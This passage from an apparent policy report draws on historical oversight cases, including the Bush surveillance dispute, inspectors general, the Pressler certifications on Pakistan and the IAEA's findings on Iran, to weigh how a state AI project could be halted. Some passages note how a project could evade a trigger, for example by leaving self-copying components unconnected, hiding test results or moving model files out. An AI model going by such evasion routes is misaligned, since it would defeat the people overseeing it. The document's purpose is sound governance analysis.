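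- **March 10.** Gonzales and Bush's chief of staff, Andrew Card, took the renewal to Ashcroft in intensive care. Comey later testified that Ashcroft repeated the legal objections and said that Comey was now the attorney general.
- **March 11.** Bush signed the renewal, and Gonzales certified it instead. The new text asserted that the president's powers as commander in chief displaced any law to the contrary.
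- **March 12.** At about 1:30 a.m., Mueller drafted a letter withdrawing the FBI from the program. He would resign if Bush ordered the FBI to continue without further legal advice from the attorney general. Comey and Goldsmith also drafted resignation letters. That morning Comey and Mueller each spoke to Bush alone, and Bush told Mueller to work with Comey and others on the legal problems.
- **March 16.** Comey advised in writing that some activities had no legal basis and should end immediately. Gonzales replied that the president had already settled what the law meant.
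- **March 17.** Bush decided to change the program after all.

On March 19 Bush withdrew the NSA's authority to collect internet metadata in bulk, and the agency stopped a week later. It resumed after 110 days, when the surveillance court approved the same kind of collection. According to the leaked draft, the court's order gave the NSA essentially the same authority as before but named the data links it could use and limited how many people could see the results. The NSA soon collected data that the order did not allow. The court found that the agency had "violated its own proposed limitations" but let the collection continue.

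By January 2007, court orders also covered the other three kinds of collection. In 2008, Congress gave the government broader power to intercept international communications than Bush had claimed for the part of the program he publicly acknowledged. The refusal therefore did more to change who approved the surveillance, and on what terms, than to reduce it.

### Why the refusal had any effect

Withholding the attorney general's signature failed as a legal barrier within a day. On March 11 Addington asked Hayden whether the NSA would carry out an order that the attorney general had not signed, and Hayden decided that it would. He gave the NSA Office of the Inspector General three reasons: he knew the program's value, his own lawyers considered it legal, and the congressional leaders he had helped brief the day before supported it. Three of those leaders later denied that there had been a consensus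 to support it. Comey decided not to order the FBI out of the program because Goldsmith advised him that the president's reading of the law bound the whole executive branch.

Bush could not quickly replace Mueller and the FBI. FBI agents investigated the NSA's leads, so the program would have lost much of its use inside the country if Mueller had withdrawn. Ashcroft's chief of staff expected Ashcroft to resign as well. If the attorney general, his deputy and the director of the FBI had all left in an election year, Congress and the press would have demanded to know why, and the program might not have stayed secret.

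The inspectors general do not give Bush's reasons for changing his mind, so the threatened resignations are only the most likely explanation. Another possible explanation is that Bush had not known how serious the dispute was. Bush's response led Comey to think the president had not been fully informed, although Bush's staff had known of the objections for weeks. The threat to resign may have worked partly because it got Comey and Mueller a private conversation with the president. It also helped that Bush could meet their main demand by giving up only one of four kinds of collection, whereas the certifier of a state AI project might have to ask a president to stop the whole project.

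The renewal date also mattered because it gave the department a specific day on which to refuse. Philbin had raised his doubts in August 2003, and the department signed at least two more renewals, in December and January, before it refused one. But the date had no effect while Yoo was the only lawyer reviewing the program, and if he had stayed, the department might never have refused.

### Who was allowed to know

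Bush personally decided which lawyers and other officials not involved in day-to-day operations could learn of the program. While Yoo worked on it, only two other Justice Department officials outside the FBI knew of it: Ashcroft and James Baker, who handled the department's applications to the surveillance court. Ashcroft heard of the program on the day he first certified it. Baker got access only after he noticed "strange, unattributed" language that hinted at a secret program. Yoo's supervisor never got access and learned of Yoo's role from the press. Ashcroft unsuccessfully asked the White House to give his deputy and his chief of staff access.

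More than 500 people knew of the program by June 2002, and over 3,000 by January 2007, nearly two-thirds of them at the NSA, so keeping the number of people small cannot explain the reliance on one lawyer, Yoo. Adding three or four lawyers would hardly have increased the risk of a leak, but it would have made it much more likely that someone noticed his mistakes. The Justice Department's inspector general called the reliance on one lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate" and concluded that the White House's controls had undermined the department's legal review.

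The NSA's lawyers knew of the program from the start but could not read Yoo's opinion. When the agency's general counsel asked for it, Addington refused but read him a few paragraphs over a secure telephone. In December 2003 the NSA's inspector general also asked for it, and Addington refused. The inspector general found it "strange" to run a legally doubtful program without knowing the legal theory behind it, though he said this had not prevented him from overseeing the program.

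The NSA's inspector general had learned of the program in August 2002, ten months after it began. According to the NSA's general counsel at the time, Bush would not allow him to be told sooner. Hayden thought it would have been inappropriate to tell him before operations had settled down, and the inspector general had only taken office that April. He soon found that staff had broken the president's rules at least twice, largely because they were not allowed to read them. In February 2003 his office discovered that nobody had reported some violations to the usual overseers, because those overseers lacked clearance to see the reports. At his urging, Hayden began giving managers a written explanation of the rules and reporting violations to the White House.

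His office was much less useful on the question that divided the Justice Department and the White House, which was whether Bush had the power to issue the authorization. It checked only whether the NSA was following the authorization's terms. The inspector general and the agency's lawyers had also read the authorization as allowing the bulk collection of internet metadata, which the Justice Department later refused to support.

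### What the reviewers could not obtain

Congress ordered the joint review in July 2008, more than a year after the program had ended. The inspectors general interviewed about 200 people, but Ashcroft, Yoo, Addington, Card and former CIA director George Tenet declined or did not respond. As a result, the inspectors general could not establish how Yoo got the assignment or how hard Ashcroft had pressed for more lawyers. The NSA's inspector general also asked the White House for records of its meetings about the program, but had received no answer when his office finished its report.

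Congress received the full findings in July 2009, but the public got only a short summary. The summary described one activity that Bush had already acknowledged and called everything else "Other Intelligence Activities", so readers could not tell what the Justice Department had refused to certify. The full report was entirely classified until agencies declassified parts of it, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General (2019). A redacted version came out in April 2015, after *The New York Times* sued for it, and a fuller one came out that September.

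### An inspector general's powers

Most federal inspectors general get their powers from the Inspector General Act of 1978, which lets them audit and investigate their agencies and entitles them to the agencies' records. They can subpoena documents from outsiders, but most cannot compel a former official to testify, which is why Yoo and Ashcroft could decline. Inspectors general report to Congress twice a year through the agency's head, who may add comments. If they find an especially serious problem, they can report it at once to the agency's head, who must send the report to Congress within seven days.

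The Act does not let an inspector general stop a program. The office makes recommendations, and Congress barred agencies from giving it responsibility for running programs, since it would then have to audit its own decisions.

An agency's head normally may not block an inspector general's audit or investigation, except on national security grounds. The defense secretary, for example, can stop one that requires access to intelligence or sensitive operational plans if the secretary decides that national security requires it. The Act gives similar powers to the attorney general and the secretaries of the treasury and homeland security, and other laws give them to the CIA director and the director of national intelligence. Congress must receive an explanation, which makes a formal block politically damaging. The energy secretary has no such power, so an inspector general would be harder to block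 if a state AI project belonged to the Department of Energy instead of the Pentagon. But as the NSA program showed, the White House can get much the same result by not telling an inspector general that a program exists.

### The dismissals of January 2025

A president can also dismiss inspectors general for any reason, but the law requires 30 days' notice to Congress and a detailed explanation. President Trump gave neither when he fired 17 of them on January 24, 2025, including those of all but two cabinet agencies. Each received the same two-sentence email, which cited "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. Eight of the 17 sued.

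On September 24, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law. "That much is obvious," she wrote, as quoted by The Washington Times (2025). But she declined to reinstate the eight inspectors general while their case continued, because they had not shown irreparable harm. Reyes noted that Trump could lawfully remove them again after 30 days' notice, as Spector reported for Reuters. Being unable to work for those 30 days was not irreparable harm, she wrote, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025).

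That reasoning is based on the harm to the officials, but the notice period also protects Congress, which can use it to ask questions while the inspector general is still in office. Thirty days could be long enough for an inspector general to send Congress a final warning about a state AI project. If a president can skip the notice and the courts will not promptly reverse the dismissal, the inspector general loses that chance.

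*Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law* (Law and Crime, 2025) noted that a major removal case was before the Supreme Court. The court decided that case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, in June 2026. *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules* (Newhouse, 2026) quotes Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, which said the decision "reshapes our government". The case concerned a law that restricted the president's grounds for removal. The Inspector General Act requires only notice and an explanation, so its rules may survive. If Congress wanted to let presidents remove inspectors general only for misconduct, it would probably have to deny the inspectors the power to halt a project, as it would with an AGI board.

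### Checking the measurements

An inspector general is best suited to helping with the second of the five jobs involved in stopping a project, measuring where the project stands. The office should not run the safety tests, but it can check whether the project ran them properly and reported every result. In 2006, the NSA's inspector general did a similar check on a random sample of the phone numbers and internet addresses in the United States whose communications the agency was intercepting. Every one in the sample met Bush's criteria, and the office concluded with 95% confidence that at least 95% of all the targeted numbers and addresses did too.

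A sample of 59 is enough for that conclusion. If 5% of a large set broke the rules, the chance that a random sample of 59 would contain no violations is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. An inspector general could use the same method to check whether an AI project had passed on its test results to a certifier, but finding nothing missing would be less reassuring, because one concealed result could be the one that mattered. To be equally confident that the project had hidden fewer than one result in 1,000, the inspector general would need to check about 3,000 and find nothing missing. The method also works only if the sample comes from complete records, which the project itself would keep.

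An inspector general could also make the finding if the trigger were a plain fact, such as whether staff had given a model internet access without permission. Few of these offices have the technical knowledge to estimate the probability of loss of control, though Congress could fund a special inspector general for an AGI project who hired people with that knowledge. Setting the threshold is a political choice, and only someone with authority over the project can order a halt or permit a restart. Before a restart, the inspector general could check that the project had made the repairs it promised.

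## Congress and the annual certification on Pakistan's bomb

An inspector general can warn Congress about a secret project, but someone then has to judge how serious the danger is. In the 1980s Congress left one such judgment to the president. Pakistan was secretly working on a nuclear bomb while receiving billions of dollars in US aid. Under the Pressler amendment of 1985, that aid would end unless the president certified each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush kept certifying this until October 1990, although their intelligence agencies reported that Pakistan was getting very close to having one.

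### How the amendment worked

An older law, the Symington amendment of 1976, barred aid to certain countries that enriched uranium for weapons. President Carter used it to suspend aid to Pakistan in 1979, after the US discovered the country's enrichment plant at Kahuta. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the US began sending weapons through Pakistan to the Afghan rebels. The Reagan administration got Congress to waive the Symington amendment for five years. MERIP's *Pakistan After Reagan* (1988) puts the aid program that followed at $3.2 billion, with another $4 billion planned for 1988 to 1993. Only Israel and Egypt received more US aid.

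In 1984 Senator Alan Cranston proposed a new condition on this aid. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee replaced his text with one from three Republicans, including Larry Pressler. In a book excerpt published by Penguin India, Pressler writes that Cranston's version would have ended the aid sooner, but that Republicans controlled the Senate and wanted a Republican name on the amendment.

The final text required the president to certify that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that the aid would "reduce significantly the risk" that it would come to possess one. Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* calls the first a matter of fact and the second a matter of judgment, and argues that the amendment really favored continued aid. That seems right, because the first condition would fail only at the end of a bomb program, and a president who wanted to send aid could easily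 believe that it reduced the risk.

As under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, the money stopped by default, and a signed certificate let it continue. Under *22 USC 2375*, the certificate goes to the Speaker of the House and the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, but neither has to agree with it.

### The intelligence behind the certificates

Reagan certified Pakistan on October 27, 1986. About a week later, the newspaper article *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near* described intelligence reports that Pakistan had enriched uranium to 93.5%, suitable for a bomb, and had tested the kind of high explosives used to detonate one. Pakistan was reportedly "two screwdriver turns" from a complete weapon. An official said the administration still had "serious concerns" and that the certificate did not imply approval of the program.

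Pakistan's ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, had promised Reagan not to enrich uranium above 5%. In August 1987 Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, told Zia that the US had information that the Kahuta plant had exceeded 90% enrichment. Zia laughed and replied that the US would "have to accept my word". The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) includes the declassified record of this meeting.

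Armacost had gone to Pakistan partly because of a smuggling case. In July, US authorities had arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani-born businessman who was trying to buy beryllium, a metal used in bombs, and a special steel used in enrichment plants. A third law, the Solarz amendment, required the US to cut off aid to a government that smuggled such goods out of the country. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted Reagan to apply the amendment.

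The State Department urged caution because of Afghanistan. Its notes for a classified briefing of Congress warned against "weakening the President's hand in discussions with the Soviets", which were at a critical stage. In November Secretary of State George Shultz recommended that Reagan certify Pakistan again. Adelman asked in a memorandum for a delay, to press Pakistan to stop enriching uranium and smuggling, but even he did not argue there that Pakistan already had a bomb.

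Reagan signed the certificate on December 17, the same day a jury convicted Pervez. *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act* (Reagan, 1987) is a single sentence that repeats the words of the law. In a letter to the Speaker, Reagan added that aid was the best way to dissuade Pakistan from acquiring a bomb. Twelve days later, the State Department's intelligence chief wrote that Pakistan's smuggling network "could not exist without the umbrella of government approval, protection, and funding".

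In January 1988 Reagan waived the Symington and Solarz amendments. The White House (1988) acknowledged Pakistan's "activities in the nuclear weapons development area" but said that cutting off aid would harm US strategic interests. Reagan could therefore override the cutoff openly, without disputing the facts. The Pressler amendment had no waiver, so a president who wanted to continue aid had to certify that the facts met the law's conditions. When a law allows no waiver, officials can come under more pressure to make a finding that avoids the cutoff.

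Representative James Leach warned in 1987 that the Solarz amendment put an administration so much on the spot that a waiver was "virtually inevitable". Myron Brilliant thought the deeper problem was that Reagan had never been willing to withdraw the aid. In *Pakistan*, a 1989 law review comment, he argues that concern about the Soviet Union had taken priority over preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

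### What it means to possess a bomb

The amendment did not define "possess". Suppose a country has made the uranium core, the explosives and the firing circuits but keeps them in separate buildings. On a narrow reading it possesses only parts, but on a broad reading it possesses a bomb, because its engineers could assemble one whenever they liked. Reagan's certificates may have been true on the narrow reading even if every intelligence report was accurate.

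The narrow reading also gave officials a reason not to learn too much. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* describes their fear that certification would become impossible if Pakistan told them the truth.

In 1989, President Bush certified that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Several officials later said they had known at the time that Pakistan had probably crossed some of the "red lines" drawn by earlier administrations, which covered steps such as enriching uranium and assembling a device. Crossing one did not necessarily count as possession. In October 1990 Bush did not certify, and most aid stopped. The US could no longer deliver 28 F-16 fighters that Pakistan had ordered, and Pressler (1995) told the Senate almost five years later that they were still undelivered.

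By then the government was using a broader reading, under which having bomb components was enough to rule out certification. After the cutoff, a US official named Bartholomew gave Pakistan three conditions for regaining certification, according to the summary of a British diplomatic record in NonPro Archive's *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023). The Pakistanis said they had met two of them, including a halt to producing highly enriched uranium, but they refused to destroy their bomb cores and other components, citing domestic politics. Bartholomew replied that the president could not possibly certify Pakistan while it had the cores.

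The change has two plausible explanations, and both may be true. Pakistan may have completed bomb cores between 1987 and 1990, or the US may have needed Pakistan less after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. The timing fits the second explanation suspiciously well, but it does not rule out the first, because nobody outside Pakistan knows exactly when it could first have built a working bomb. A Congressional Research Service report, republished as Eurasia Review's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons*, calls the date unclear. The book chapter *Pakistan's Nuclear Program* argues that the country may have been a covert nuclear power as early as 1979.

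A trigger for a state AI project could fail in the same way if it named only a finished system, such as "an AI that can copy itself to outside computers". The project could build all the components, leave them unconnected and truthfully report that no such system existed. A trigger based on an earlier step, like Zia's 5% limit on enrichment, would be harder to evade. US intelligence had evidence that Pakistan had passed that limit years before the aid stopped.

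People also disagree about whether the cutoff did any good. In a 1995 Senate debate published by govinfo, critics argued that it had punished Pakistan while leaving India free to build weapons. Congress exempted most economic aid that year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000). Pakistan announced six nuclear tests in May 1998, just after India's. But if Pakistan really did stop producing highly enriched uranium after losing the aid, the cutoff restrained its weapons program in a way that the aid had not.

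### Richard Barlow and the officials he accused

Richard Barlow followed Pakistan's program as an analyst at the CIA, the arms control agency and the Pentagon. In 1989 he complained that senior officials, including a deputy assistant secretary of defense, were misleading Congress about it. The government fired him and took away his security clearance, according to a Washington Post article quoted in BASIC's *What, me worry?*. In a November 2025 interview carried by The Tribune, Barlow said that officials had lied to Congress because they needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. One dispute was over F-16 fighters, which Barlow says the government knew could carry nuclear weapons when it sold them to Pakistan (NDTV, *We Knew F-16s Could Carry Nukes*).

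Officials defended the policy on other grounds, arguing that Pakistan did not possess a device, that the certificates did not amount to approval, and that the US would lose its influence over Pakistan if it cut off aid. These arguments are compatible with Barlow's claim that officials knew how far the program had advanced, and the declassified record shows that they knew about the enrichment. Proving that they lied would require a transcript of what they told Congress in closed sessions.

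But some members of Congress knew of the evidence. In May 1986 Representative Stephen Solarz, who wrote the smuggling law, went to Pakistan and told Zia that US intelligence pointed to weapons-grade enrichment at Kahuta. A House subcommittee held a hearing within weeks of the Pervez arrest, and its chairman and the chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee asked Reagan to suspend aid. Congress still accepted the certificate that December. MERIP attributes this to the sensitive stage of the Afghan talks rather than to confidence that Pakistan had held back. BASIC's *Congressional oversight?* discusses an article that used Barlow's case to examine whether Congress really wanted to know.

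The certificate was convenient for members of Congress because it let them oppose Pakistan's bomb by passing the amendment and still support the Afghan war by approving the aid. If the certificate later proved false, the responsibility would fall on the president, who had signed it.

### Why Congress could not reserve the finding for itself

There was also a legal obstacle. For decades, Congress had written laws that let the executive branch act unless one chamber, both chambers or sometimes a committee objected, an arrangement called the legislative veto. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1983, two years before the Pressler amendment.

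The case concerned Jagdish Chadha, a foreign student who had stayed in the US after his visa expired. The attorney general had suspended his deportation, and the House of Representatives had voted to reverse that decision. The court held that such a vote was lawmaking, which the Constitution allows only through "passage by a majority of both Houses and presentment to the President", as quoted in Ballotpedia's *Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) v. Chadha*. In a separate opinion, Justice Lewis Powell (1983) noted that Congress had put legislative vetoes into "literally hundreds" of laws. After *Chadha*, Congress could not write a law that let a committee stop a government project by voting that it was too dangerous.

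Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court stopped Congress from giving such a power to an officer whom Congress could remove. A 1985 budget law had set a maximum deficit for each year, falling to zero in 1991. If the expected deficit was too far above the limit, the comptroller general, who heads GAO, would report the required spending cuts and the president would have to order them. This was a termination trigger with a number, a certifier and an automatic result. But Congress could remove the comptroller general by joint resolution, and in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the court ruled the arrangement unconstitutional because Congress may not keep the power to remove an officer who carries out the law. It did not matter that a president could veto the resolution, or that Congress had never removed a comptroller general.

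Charles Bowsher, then comptroller general, told a House committee that GAO could no longer perform this role. *The Supreme Court's Ruling in Bowsher v. Synar* (Bowsher, 1986) explains that the problem was who could remove him from office, not GAO's competence or the quality of its figures. In 1987 Congress gave the job to the president's budget office instead.

Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress has had little power to protect such an officer from the president either. GAO could still investigate a state AI project and publish its findings, but they would not bind anyone.

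### What committees can still do

Congressional committees have four main tools for restraining a project:

- **Demand reports.** A law can require a project to report each major step and then wait, say for 30 days, before taking it. The wait gives Congress time to act, but the project can go ahead if Congress does nothing.
- **Hold hearings.** A committee can question officials under oath, in closed session if necessary. The Senate can also refuse to confirm a nominee who will not promise to cooperate.
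- **Withhold money.** The spending committees can leave a project out of the next budget or attach conditions to its funds.
- **Pass a law.** A committee can write a bill to end the project, which then needs the support of both chambers.

Passing a law to stop the project is very hard if the president wants it to continue, because Congress would have to override a veto. With every member voting, an override takes 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators, so 34 senators can block it.

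Congress could reverse this advantage by authorizing the project for only one year at a time. The project would then need a new law each year to continue, and either 218 representatives or 51 senators could end it by voting no. This comes close to restoring the one-chamber veto by lawful means.

In practice, members might never get a separate vote on a project, because Congress often puts many programs into one large spending bill and few members would vote against the whole bill to stop one of them. The annual aid to Pakistan also shows that a majority may not want to stop a project. Members could have refused the money in any year without relying on the president's certificate.

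### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

All four tools depend on a committee knowing what the project is doing and being willing to restrain it. No committee has known more about a secret program than the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw US nuclear weapons and nuclear power from 1946 to 1977. It had 18 members, half from each chamber, and the law entitled it to be "fully and currently informed" of everything done by the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the bombs and promoted nuclear power.

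The committee had exclusive control over atomic energy bills. It had about 20 staff, when most committees could have only ten. From 1951, long before *Chadha*, it also had legislative vetoes. *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 Congressional Research Service study of whether the committee was a good model for overseeing intelligence, describes it as possibly the most powerful committee in the history of Congress.

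The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had access to nuclear secrets. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the United States had or where they were, and he found out only when he joined the joint committee in 1971.

Symington was also "admittedly shocked" by how close the committee was to the agencies it oversaw. He was especially disturbed by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who wanted billions of dollars for nuclear-powered ships. The committee had defended the Atomic Energy Commission against criticism from the House Appropriations Committee, and once kept the Senate in session until dawn to get a budget compromise that the commission would accept. Observers credited the committee with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb and with almost all the progress in civilian nuclear power. Harold Green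 and Allen Rosenthal, who studied the committee in 1961, thought its essence was a "positive sense of mission". They believed that without it the country would almost certainly have spent much less on atomic energy.

"Capture" does not quite describe this, because the committee was often keener than the agency, which Green and Rosenthal called "willing but cautious". From 1957 the committee used its power over legislation to start projects that the administration opposed. Its members believed in nuclear technology, as did many people outside the committee during the Cold War. Access to secrets may therefore not have changed their minds, but it did not make them more cautious.

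Secrecy made this enthusiasm harder to challenge, because most people who knew enough to object supported the program. Few other members of Congress knew much about atomic energy, and the committee guarded its information, so the rest of Congress usually followed its lead. The committee also settled many important questions privately with the executive branch.

The committee sometimes acted as a check. In the 1950s it fought the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, for withholding information. In late 1960 its members toured US nuclear weapons bases in Europe and were alarmed by how lightly some of the weapons were guarded. They pressed the government to fit electronic locks, which President Kennedy ordered in 1962. In 1973 the committee held hearings on reactor safety. These interventions made the program more accountable or safer, but did not shrink it.

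By then the arrangement was losing support. Critics objected that the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and in 1974 Congress split the commission into two agencies. Other committees took over parts of the joint committee's work. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the joint committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". The House stripped it of power in January 1977, and Congress voted in August to abolish it. The abolition became law on September 20, according to the statute published by govinfo.

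The "fully and currently informed" rule survived, and Congress used the same words when it created today's intelligence committees. A committee overseeing a state AI project would need the same access, but giving it a monopoly on information, as the joint committee had, would be a mistake. The joint committee's most persistent critics in Congress sat on the Appropriations Committee, which had to find the money and had no special attachment to atomic energy. For an AI project, Congress could give a second committee with a similar funding role and no special attachment to AI the same secret evidence, its own technical staff and a separate vote on the next year's funds.

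## The IAEA's findings on Iran and proposals for an international AI body

Even if Congress oversaw a state AI project well, a rival government would have little reason to believe an American committee that said the project had stopped. It might believe an international body. The closest existing example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not use their nuclear material to build them. Its board found Iran in breach of its obligations in 2005 and again on June 12, 2025. Israel attacked Iran the day after the second finding, and Iran has not let inspectors into its bombed nuclear sites since.

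### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Iran belongs to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, so it has a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that requires it to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors verify it. The inspectors report to the agency's director general, now Rafael Grossi, who reports to a board of 35 member states. The board votes on whether a country is in "non-compliance" and can report it to the UN Security Council. The Council can order a country to stop a program and impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) can veto a resolution.

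The certifier is therefore a group of governments voting on technical evidence. The members of the heart drug board and the Vela panel were individual experts, who could reach the conclusion the evidence supported without consulting a foreign ministry.

In September 2005 the IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. Venezuela cast the only vote against, and Russia and China abstained, according to the Arms Control Association. The board set no date for reporting Iran to the UN Security Council, giving Iran another chance to cooperate. It reported Iran in February 2006, after a second vote.

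Later that year, in resolution 1737, the Council required Iran to suspend all work on enriching uranium. Iran did not comply, and the Council passed a series of sanctions, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. The Council lifted the sanctions in 2015, when Iran accepted limits on its program in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China.

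### What the inspectors claimed in 2025

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later went well beyond the deal's limits. Inspectors also found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. In November 2024 the board asked Grossi for a full assessment, which he delivered on May 31, 2025.

The IAEA concluded that three of the sites had belonged to an undeclared nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work there had used undeclared material. It had "no credible indications" of an ongoing undeclared program, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, which adds that US intelligence agencies had reached a similar view. But the inspectors could not tell whether Iran had used up the undeclared material, mixed it with declared material or kept it out of their sight, so Grossi could not confirm that Iran's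 nuclear program was entirely peaceful.

On June 12 the board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failure to cooperate since 2019 was non-compliance. The board also found in the resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of material to weapons. It again postponed its report to the Security Council and supported the talks then under way between Iran and the United States.

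Iran's failure to supply evidence was enough to trigger the rule, even though the board had not found that Iran was building a bomb. A similar rule is attractive for AI because a project that withholds evidence would bear the consequences, as it would under Hastings-Woodhouse's requirement for a safety case.

People can easily hear "we cannot rule it out" as "we found it", which is a weakness of this kind of finding. Grossi had to correct that impression within a week, telling Sky News that the agency could not say there was a systematic effort to build a weapon (LaPresse, 2025). He was still correcting it a year later, in June 2026, when he told reporters, "We have never said that they are doing that" (Armenpress, *IAEA has not claimed that Iran is developing nuclear weapons, Grossi says*).

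### Iran's reply

Iran had answered Grossi's assessment before the vote. Its note, which the agency circulated as the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), made several objections:

- Nobody had evidence that Iran had diverted material to military use. The treaty does not forbid enriching uranium to 60%, and inspectors were monitoring that work.
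- The board had closed its inquiry into Iran's past activities in December 2015.
- The case relied on documents and photographs from Israel, an enemy that had killed Iranian scientists.
- Saboteurs had probably contaminated the sites with uranium.
- The agency had published some claims without first discussing them with Iran or showing it the evidence.

The 2015 argument is weak because, as the Arms Control Association points out, the closed inquiry was about weapons work, while the inspectors now wanted to account for nuclear material, which is their ordinary job. The complaint about Israeli evidence is only partly right, because the inspectors themselves had detected the particles. Sabotage is possible, but the board did not consider Iran's explanations technically credible.

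Iran's last objection is harder to dismiss, because a country cannot rebut intelligence it has not seen. But showing it the intelligence may expose the source. An international AI inspector would have the same problem if its best lead were a tip from a rival's spies or an employee inside the project.

### The attack and the loss of access

Iran responded to the vote by announcing a new enrichment plant, according to UN Geneva (2025). Israel attacked on June 13, and the United States joined in bombing nuclear sites during the 12-day war that followed.

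The vote probably did not cause the attack. UN Geneva's account of the vote already mentioned an impending Israeli attack, and a campaign of that size takes more than a night to prepare. But Grossi noted that Israel often cited his assessment, so the agency's work at least helped Israel justify the war. The board had not asked anyone to use force, but a certifier cannot choose who acts on its findings once it publishes them.

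*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. It also ended most of the measurements. Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency in late June. Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the attack began, and they still do not know exactly where it is. They have also lost track of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to the 90% used in weapons. If Iran enriched it further, it would be enough for up to ten bombs. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month.

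The war therefore reduced Iran's ability to enrich uranium but also made it harder for the world to know what Iran has. It is hard to say whether the danger rose or fell overall. This tradeoff could be worse with AI, because someone could copy a model's files and move them out of a data center before an attack far more easily than they could move uranium.

Iran and the agency later agreed in Cairo on steps toward resuming inspections. On November 20, 2025, the board passed another resolution pressing Iran to comply, and Iran cancelled the agreement the same day, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* and an IAEA (2026) report.

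### How snapback reversed the veto

By then UN sanctions had returned by a route that did not depend on the board. In 2015 the Western governments expected that if Iran cheated, Russia or China might veto new sanctions. The Council's resolution 2231, which put the deal into effect, therefore contained a "snapback" procedure:

1. Any country in the deal could notify the Council that it believed Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments.
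2. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted.
3. If it did not pass one, the old sanctions applied again.

Ordinarily a veto protects the accused country from sanctions. Under snapback, sanctions would return unless a resolution kept them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. France or Britain alone could therefore bring the sanctions back.

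France, Germany and Britain gave notice on August 28, 2025, about seven weeks before the procedure was due to expire. On September 19 only four of the Council's 15 members voted for a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. It needed nine votes, so it failed without a veto. On September 26 a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes, and the sanctions returned the next day.

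Iran, Russia and China do not accept the result. Iran has long argued that the Europeans broke their side of the deal after the United States withdrew. Russia calls snapback illegal and says that resolution 2231 expired on October 18, 2025, and that this ended the Council's consideration of Iran's program. France replies that snapback had legally restored the earlier resolutions three weeks before that date, and that the UN secretary-general acknowledged this, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Most of the Council had already refused to treat a snapback notice as valid in 2020, when the United States tried to use the mechanism two years after leaving the deal. Even an automatic penalty therefore depends on other countries agreeing that whoever triggered it was entitled to do so.

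The reversed veto also covered only the return of the sanctions, while their enforcement still depended on ordinary votes. The restored resolutions provided for a panel of experts to monitor compliance, but the Council never approved any members. On September 17, 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the panel's mandate, although the proposal received 11 votes in favor. The sanctions remain in force, but the Council has no experts to report violations, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Western governments could set up their own monitoring team, as they did after Russia ended a similar panel on North Korea.

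An AI agreement could borrow snapback, so that a halt would not need the consent of the accused country or its friends. But snapback required only that the accuser believe a violation had occurred; no independent body had to certify it. That would be dangerous if a country could use the procedure to stop a rival's legitimate research. One remedy would be for a notice to halt training in every member country, including the accuser's. A false accusation would then also harm the country that made it, whereas the Europeans bore little of the cost of sanctions on Iran.

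### The second referral

The board reported Iran to the Council on September 9, 2026, almost 15 months after finding it in non-compliance. The same step had taken less than five months in 2005 and 2006. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against, and one member could not vote because it was behind on its payments, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

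Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicizing a technical matter. Iran's foreign ministry argued that the so-called non-compliance resulted from the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). This argument is fair for the bombed sites, which Iran had not closed to inspectors before the war, but it does not apply to the June 2025 finding, which preceded the attacks and concerned six years of poor cooperation.

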